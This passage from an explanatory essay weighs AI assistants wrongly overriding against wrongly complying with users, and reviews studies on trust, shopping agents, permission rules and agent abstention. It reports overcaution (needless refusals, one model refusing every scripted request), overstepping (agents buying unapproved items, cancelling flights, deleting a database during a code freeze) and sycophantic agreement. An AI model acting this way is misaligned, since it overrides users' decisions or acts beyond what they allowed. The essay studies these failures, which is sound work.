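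By analogy, a user whose assistant often interrupts her needlessly may dismiss its warning about the bonus and start checking that her ordinary emails have gone out. If she dismisses warnings, asking her questions could become pointless. With the earlier figures, asking is the best choice for some requests if half of the users who would regret them reconsider when asked, but it isn't the best choice for any request if only a quarter do.

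Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more damage because people notice them at once, whereas a miss can go unnoticed. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* by making both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue predicted that the digit was there or a green cue predicted that it wasn't. After each answer, the students learned whether they were right.

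Students relied on the green cues when the red cues were right 95% of the time, but showed no reliance on them when the red cues were right only 75% of the time. The green cues were 90% reliable in both cases. Making the green cues more or less reliable had no clear effect on how much students heeded the red ones. So visibility doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though with about 15 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves.

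Only 18 of the 116 flags raised by the detector in the email case are right, or 15.5%, compared with 56% of the alarms in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group. When the detector raises no flag, it is right 882 times out of 884. If users behaved like the students, they would learn to ignore the flags and would benefit less than they should from the absence of one. But half the trials in both experiments contained a real failure or target, so the students had good reason to keep looking. Users have less reason to check because most emails are fine.

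Later work on drivers is less consistent. The results of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* fit the idea that people heed warnings less when false alarms are common. But its participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings, and it cites simulator studies in which drivers heeded warnings about equally often regardless of the false alarm rate.

### How people rate the two errors

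In studies that ask people to rate a system rather than observe how they use it, misses often lower ratings more than false alarms do. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked participants to judge an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. (Müller actually placed the highlights by hand.) In one experiment, 33 people gave an average score of 95.1 out of 100 when every highlight was correct, 78.8 when the AI had also highlighted an object, and 65.3 when it had missed someone.

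Much of the difference between misses and false alarms came from the danger involved.

| Position of the missed person or wrongly highlighted object | Score after a miss | Score after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, close | 38.3 | Too few cases |
| Outside its path, close | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outside its path, medium distance | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Outside its path, far away | 80.1 | 81.8 |

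Participants rated the AI lower for dangerous misses even though Müller had told them that it couldn't assess danger. They seem to have judged errors partly by their consequences, which the threshold formula also takes into account. A user would presumably forgive an assistant more easily for sending a lunch invitation she regrets than for sending a resignation she regrets. So the ratings don't support a single ranking of the two errors for all requests.

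Two other sources suggest that misses damage trust more than false alarms do. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), participants' trust fell within ten seconds of 25.2% of false alarms but rose after 18.5% of them, and alarms that failed to sound damaged trust more. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of software that recognizes pills, cites research in which false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses. It adds that designers respond by making systems more likely to raise an alarm.

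These findings are compatible with those of Dixon and colleagues because people's stated trust is only loosely related to what they do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between participants' trust in an automated adviser and how often they followed its advice was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed it. A user might say in a survey that she is glad her assistant is careful and still dismiss its warnings without reading them.

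### Advice from people and from software

An assistant might also lose trust by leaving too much to the user. In *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020) studied this in human advisers through six experiments with 3,867 people. In the first, 196 people in Chicago parks imagined choosing between two medical procedures, neither of which was objectively better. Their doctor explained the risks, then either recommended one procedure or told them the choice was theirs. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more competent (5.08 against 4.68), more helpful (4.58 against 4.04) and no less ethical.

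Participants also preferred financial advisers who made a recommendation, and doctors who made one when the patient had not asked what to do. When participants compared two doctors side by side, 67.5% chose the one who made a recommendation. In a workplace scenario, participants found a senior colleague less helpful, but just as competent, when the colleague left the decision to them.

Kassirer and colleagues call a recommendation "paternalism", but the patient still decides, so it isn't an override. The equivalent for the resignation email is the assistant saying, "I would wait until morning, but it's up to you." Their results therefore favor an assistant that gives its opinion and then does what the user decides. They are not evidence that she would accept an assistant that held the email.

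The results also apply mainly to people who are torn. In the sixth experiment, participants chose between two raffles with help from a supposed expert, whom they could pay up to 10 cents. People who found the choice hard preferred an expert who recommended a raffle, but this preference faded and sometimes reversed among people who found it easy. A user who writes "send it immediately" probably isn't torn, so she may welcome advice less than the patients did. But Kassirer and colleagues point out that participants rated the expert who made a recommendation about the same however hard they found the choice. An adviser who doesn't know how torn someone is may therefore risk less by making a recommendation than by withholding one.

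People may want different guidance from software than from other people. Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov, in *Autonomy or Guidance*, compared the guidance people want from human experts and AI systems on health and finance. According to a blog post about the study, *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, people wanted a human expert to list the options and recommend one, but wanted an AI system only to list them. If that holds for personal assistants, "I would wait until morning" may be less welcome from an assistant than from a friend, and the assistant might do better just to mention the date of the bonus.

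That preference may not be stable. Wiesenfeld and Nov cite research in which people were much more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's, but the difference almost disappeared when the AI seemed human. They also point out that people were responding to hypothetical scenarios, and that many people already use AI agents that make decisions for them.

*Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021), a study of an actual app, found nearly the opposite preference, with 77.9% of users wanting the app to choose an activity for them. Yet users in the group that chose for themselves completed a median of 19 activities, compared with 7 in the guided group. Choosing an activity in an app matters less than choosing a medical treatment or a pension, so the guidance people want from software may depend on what is at stake.

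None of this research covers how people feel about software that acts on its own judgment. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) comes closer, with a field study of 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios in which AI assistants were proactive to different degrees. Participants broadly accepted what the paper calls "soft paternalism", which here seems to mean mild steering rather than the philosophical view about involuntary choices. They consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, including some they did not see as reducing their autonomy.

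Offering to send the email at 8 am is probably on the acceptable side of that line, and holding it without asking is probably not. But people's resistance doesn't directly measure harm to their autonomy, since they may object to an autonomous action simply because they find it unsettling or because they expect the assistant to get it wrong.

### Refusing with a reason

People's reaction to an override may also depend on how the assistant presents it. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulated environment for testing when and how robots should refuse. They also asked 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots' responses to ten risky requests. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity.

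| The robot's response | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| It lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| It refuses and says it is worried that someone could get hurt | 6.11 |
| It refuses and offers to fetch a dolly | 6.20 |

So people don't distrust a robot just because it disobeys. But Kuzmenko and Shvai did not ask anyone to rate a blunt refusal, so the figures can't show how much the explanation or the alternative added. Every request was also clearly dangerous, so refusing was always the right choice, and participants never saw a robot refuse a safe request, such as lifting a crate that posed no danger.

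The simulation has a similar gap. The formula that updates a simulated person's trust after each step includes no reduction for needless refusals. Trust rises after a safe outcome and falls after an accident. It also rises whenever the robot explains a refusal, even an unnecessary one.

In Kuzmenko and Shvai's study, one robot that followed fixed rules refused 10.8 requests per episode, and 87% of its refusals were justified. A robot trained by trial and error refused 19.2, and 78% were justified. The trained robot made about four needless refusals per episode and the rule-following robot made between one and two, but the simulated person's trust was 0.98 out of 1 in the trained robot and 0.52 in the other. The trained robot also had accidents on 0.5% of risky requests, compared with 24.9%, so a real person might well trust it more, though she would probably also mind the needless refusals.

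If an assistant refuses to send the resignation email, it could tell the user that the bonus is due on Friday and offer to send the email at 8 am. The explanation lets her check its reasoning, and she may know something about the bonus that the assistant doesn't. But a persuasive explanation could also make her more willing to accept a wrongful override, and she would then be trusting the assistant because it explained itself well, even though its judgment was poor.

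None of these studies directly compares wrongful override with wrongful compliance by an assistant. Müller and Wiczorek and colleagues compared both errors, but in systems that only detect things, while Kuzmenko and Shvai studied disobedience only where it was right. A direct test would have to expose people to both errors at similar stakes, then measure how much they say they trust the assistant and whether they heed its next warning.

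### Trust that an assistant has not earned

More trust isn't always better for the user, so even a precise measure of how much trust each error loses would not settle where the threshold should be. Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches what a system can do. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* explains that people who trust a system too much accept its mistakes, while those who trust it too little reject useful help.

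People are not very good at telling good advice from bad. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed the automated adviser on 74.6% of ordinary trials and on 68% of the trials where its advice was wrong. In the raffle experiment, Kassirer and colleagues chose at random which raffle the expert recommended, so the recommendation was no better than a coin toss. People who found the choice hard still thought an expert who made a recommendation was more competent than one who didn't, and paid that expert more. Learning how their raffle turned out did not change this preference. That is partly reasonable, since someone can follow good advice and still lose a raffle. But the experiment shows that an expert can gain trust by giving a confident recommendation that contains no useful information.

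An assistant that always complies can also earn more trust than it deserves. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, it gives only 20 users a reason to complain. An assistant that asks about every flagged request gives up to 100 users a reason, because it asks 98 of them a needless question and misses two requests that users regret. But if users answer reliably, the assistant that always complies does more harm (800 points, compared with 312), so a developer who counted complaints would choose the more harmful one. Approval ratings can mislead in the same way, as they did for potentially disempowering conversations with Claude.

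Anderson and colleagues describe opposing pressures on developers. Heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it and use the assistant less, so many assistants avoid unsolicited advice and treat respect for autonomy as doing whatever the prompt asks unless a safety rule applies. But such an assistant can be safe in the usual sense and still serve its users badly.

A user may also feel more in control than she is. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI's text doesn't by itself give a person control over the action the text carries out. If the assistant drafted her resignation after an hour of sympathetic conversation, the fact that she pressed "send" doesn't show that the decision was entirely hers.

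Losing trust in an assistant harms the user when the assistant deserves that trust. The assistant that asks about flagged requests saves its users 488 points per 1,000 requests compared with one that always complies. Suppose one wrongful override in ten makes a user switch to an assistant that always complies for her next 1,000 requests. That adds about 49 points to C_o, raising it from 10 to 59 and the override threshold from 0.2 to about 0.6. If one wrongful compliance in ten also drives a user away, C_c rises from 40 to 89 and the threshold is about 0.4.

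These figures are invented, but they show that lost trust can matter more than the original delay. They apply only if the assistant is better than the one she switches to. If it is no better, she loses nothing by leaving, and the threshold should stay at 0.2. The developer loses a customer either way, so a developer who sets the threshold by tracking how many users leave may choose one that suits the developer better than the users.

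## Where people and current assistants draw the line

A developer who sets one override threshold for every user will set it too high or too low for some of them. People differ in how likely they are to take a request back, which changes p, and in how much each error harms them, which changes the right threshold for them.

Suppose half of an assistant's users are like the user with the resignation email, with a C_o of 10, a C_c of 40 and a threshold of 0.2. The other half hate being second-guessed, so their C_o is 40 and their threshold is 0.5. The assistant estimates p at 0.3 for everyone.

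| Policy at p = 0.3 | Expected cost if C_o is 10 | Expected cost if C_o is 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every email | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Hold every email | 7 | 28 | 17.5 |
| Use each person's own threshold | 7 | 12 | 9.5 |

Personal thresholds save 2.5 points per request compared with the best single policy, but only if the assistant knows which group each user belongs to. If it misclassifies users more than about 24% of the time, it would do better to send every email.

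### A shopping agent with three choices

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) measured how much people differ in what they would let a shopping agent do, and how well software can predict what they would allow. They wrote 270 cases about buying clothes or booking hotels, based on real customer reviews. In the most favorable version of each case, the product suits the customer's taste, the available information settles her main worry (such as whether shoes will fit), the price is normal and she can get her money back. In other versions, one or two of these conditions are worse. For example, reviews disagree about the fit, the sale is final, or an unrated seller offers an unexplained discount.

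Fifteen people labeled the cases as if they were the customer, choosing the most they would let the agent do: not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. One person labeled all 270 cases and the others labeled 60 each, for a total of 1,110 labels. The researchers also gave the cases to 16 language models under five standing instructions. The most cautious instruction told the agent to ask if there was any doubt, and the most permissive began "Just buy the best match" and told it not to check.

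An agent told to "just buy" can comply wrongly, by buying something the user would have rejected, or override wrongly, by holding back when the user meant the instruction. Shimizu and colleagues score these errors as *overreach* and *overcaution*. They order the agent's three choices from declining, to confirming with the user, to buying. An agent that buys when the user wanted to confirm has overreached by one step, and an agent that declines when the user would have let it buy has been overcautious by two. Each score is the average number of steps across the cases.

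The scores don't correspond exactly to wrongful override and wrongful compliance. Asking for confirmation when the person would have allowed an automatic purchase counts toward the overcaution score, although asking isn't an override. In practice the agents rarely asked. Under the prompt that only delegated the purchase, they asked for confirmation in 4% of cases, while the annotators chose that option in 50%. A bigger problem is that the annotators judged each case once, not once for each standing instruction. Someone who had told an agent not to check would presumably allow it to do more, so the overreach scores under the most permissive instruction probably overstate wrongful compliance.

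### What the models bought

Under the two most cautious instructions, overreach ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. When the instruction told the agents not to check, the models differed widely. GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-4-Scout scored above 0.85 for overreach and at most 0.12 for overcaution. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models had the lowest overreach and the highest overcaution, up to 0.61.

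The instruction affected purchases at least as much as the choice of model did. In the most favorable clothing cases, the agents bought 34% of the time under the most cautious instruction and 97% under the most permissive. When information about the customer's main worry was missing or contradictory, they bought 0% and about 40% of the time, respectively. In 60% of the purchases they made despite this problem, the agents had recorded it.

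The assistants were good at obeying an explicit limit, and almost never bought when the price was 20% above the customer's stated maximum. They paid much less attention to her taste. They bought 89% of the items described as a poor match for it, although only 29% of the annotators' labels allowed an automatic purchase in those cases.

The agents' treatment of final sales is more worrying. They held back on 92% of the clothes that the customer could not return when given the most cautious instruction, but on only 17% when given the most permissive. Yet the annotators agreed most about these purchases, and nearly all of them wanted to confirm first. So under the most permissive instruction, most of the agents gave little weight to whether a purchase could be undone.

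### Predicting one person's line

Even in the most favorable cases, 59% of the labels did not allow an automatic purchase. People allowed automatic booking in 50% of labels for hotels, but automatic purchases in only 25% for clothes. In a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

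The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed most over price and taste. The disagreement could mean that people draw the line in different places, or just that the cases were ambiguous and people answered carelessly.

The researchers trained a simple statistical model on some of a person's labels and tested it on the rest. With 30 to 40 labels, it predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 0.79, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93 across individuals, and careless answers wouldn't be that predictable. In a related test, models trained on each person's own labels had a median accuracy of about 0.72, while those trained on everybody else's labels scored between 0.30 and 0.68.

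An accuracy of 0.79 is less impressive than it sounds, because most people usually gave the same answer. In another comparison, always guessing a person's more common answer was right 68% of the time. A model that combined the person's own labels with a starting estimate from other people's labels reached 82%, while choosing the best of 80 combinations of language model and instruction for each person reached only 72%. Changing the instruction makes an agent buy more or less often, but it doesn't help it identify which purchases a particular person would want to check.

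In the example with two groups of users, an assistant that was wrong 21% of the time would save only 0.3 of the possible 2.5 points per request. The comparison is loose, since Shimizu and colleagues predicted single decisions, not types of people. Still, a personal threshold needs fairly good predictions to beat a sensible common one.

The model also failed to generalize between clothes and hotels. Within one domain, it predicted a person's choice among the three options with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.91. Across domains, its accuracy fell to 0.31 to 0.32, about the same as guessing. This is weak evidence, because the test used only the one person who had labeled every case, a member of the research team. If the result holds more widely, an assistant can infer little about a user's resignation from her habits with lunch invitations. The same problem arose with using her past decisions to infer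 how bad each error would be.

The annotators were also playing roles, so they spent no money and didn't have to use what was bought. They came from the researchers' own professional and academic circles, and none of them labeled the same case twice to check that their answers were consistent. Two of them also wrote the paper, though excluding them changed the results little. The study is good evidence that people draw different lines in imagined cases, but weaker evidence of where they would draw them with their own money.

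### Rules that users write themselves

An assistant could also ask users to say in advance which actions they would allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as adding travel insurance or reading private messages, were overreach.

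One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions a language model passed to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | A model screened actions | Wrote their own rules |
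|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not improve protection. People with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. The gap of about 15 points with the model-screened group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

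Most people used their rules to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow". The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the tasks required. Those 11 cases resemble that of the user who told her assistant to hold anything she writes after 10 pm and now wants an email sent, because her own rule is blocking something she asked for.

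The experiment doesn't establish why people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for the actions they had marked "ask", and more than half of them joined after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar among those who joined earlier. An action counted as "overreach" if it went beyond the assigned task, whether or not the person regretted it. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have been glad to have it.

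Some evidence suggests that people don't always keep to the limits they set for an agent. Before the simulated day, participants said what an agent should do in eight similar situations. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" later faced a matching action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it. They may have learned something from the details, or the request may have been easier to accept than to refuse. An assistant trying to follow such a person's wishes would have to choose between the earlier answer and the later one.

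When Shimizu and colleagues turned each annotator's labels into a short written policy and gave it to the models, unauthorized purchases fell for all 16 models, by an average of 35 percentage points. But the share of authorized purchases that the agents failed to make on their own rose from 15% to 36%, partly because they asked more needless questions.

### Knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a wider range of work than shopping, including travel, files and payments. It used 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question about the other. The second task might leave out a detail, contain contradictory instructions or involve a tool that fails partway through.

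On average, the models got 80.6% right when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% and 43.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). No model got both tasks right in more than 59.5% of pairs.

The difference is probably larger than these averages suggest, because some failures to act were due to the difficulty of the task rather than too much caution. When Liu and colleagues counted only the pairs in which a model had completed the first task, the median model still failed to hold back on 41% of the second tasks.

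Some agents canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When a problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it. As with the final sales, the possibility of lasting harm had little effect. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and in 61.8% of those that only called for a report.

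These failures resemble wrongful compliance in one of its senses, because the user would withdraw her instruction if she learned that no other flight was available. They are not evidence about a user who knows all the facts and will feel differently tomorrow. Liu and colleagues tested nothing later than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better. But newer versions did not always do better in their tests. Successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back, while successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back.

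### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent didn't do a task the way its user expected. They found 6,623 failures of 23 kinds. Five of those kinds bear on the choice between overriding and complying.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
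| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Agreed with the user against the evidence | 1.4% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Ignored instructions were about nine times as common as undue agreement, but that doesn't necessarily make wrongful override the main problem, because an agent can ignore an instruction without judging what is good for the user. Replit's agent apparently did this when it deleted a database during a code freeze. The posts were mostly about programming, where agents often lose track of instructions during long tasks.

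These figures are also shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had come across them. Of the 17 asked about undue agreement, 15 had experienced it, although it made up only 1.4% of the reports. Across all 23 kinds of failure, how often people reported one on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many surveyed users had experienced it.

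The posts also probably miss many cases in which an agent should have asked, because people complain about the failures they notice. The surveyed users expected more serious failures to be harder to spot, and they counted taking a consequential step without asking among the failures that were both serious and hard to notice. They rated needless questions among the least serious, at 1.93 out of 5.

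### Opposite answers to the same person

Models can make opposite choices when given the same conversation. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) uses three short scripts in which a distressed user says that people look down on them for being thirty. The user then asks which luxury item would look impressive, where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee ran each script 100 times with each of three models (900 sessions) and checked whether the reply helped with the request.

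Claude 4.6 helped in none of its sessions, GPT 5.4 in 91% and Grok 4.1 in 99%. More than 90% of the replies from each model explained that the bag, the partner or the new body would not fix the underlying problem, but GPT and Grok usually helped anyway. Lee calls one version of this *adaptive capitulation*, in which the model expresses sympathy with the user about an unfair world and then treats that unfairness as a reason to help.

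Whether that is a failure depends on what the user would think later. If the user would have stood by the request for a handbag recommendation, Claude wrongly overrode it every time, but if the user would have taken it back, GPT and Grok wrongly complied in almost every session. Nobody can say which is true, because the user was a script. The 900 sessions also repeat only three conversations, so they measure precisely how these models handle those scripts but show little about how the models treat distressed users in general.

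Claude's refusals are hard to reconcile with the preference for autonomy in Anthropic's constitution, at least in the handbag case. Lee also criticizes Claude for treating the user's goal as entirely illegitimate. But Claude refused openly, so the user could look for the information elsewhere.

### Which error is more common

Current evidence suggests that agents with tools and an instruction to finish a job err mainly by doing too much. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested were better at acting than at holding back, and many models in the shopping study bought things that people would have wanted to check. But this pattern can easily reverse. Under the most cautious instruction, the shopping agents passed up about two thirds of the most favorable purchases, and Claude refused every request in Lee's scripts. Which error is more common therefore depends on the instructions and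 the task as well as the model.

Making an agent more cautious overall mostly trades one error for the other, but a more targeted check may avoid this. Shimizu and colleagues added a second, cheaper model that checked only whether the product information for each proposed purchase settled the customer's main worry. If it did not, the agent had to confirm with the customer before buying. This stopped every purchase on weak evidence, even under the most permissive instruction, and led to a needless question in only 2% of purchases where the evidence was good. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had written the cases to differ in exactly that respect, and they have not tried the check in a real shop.
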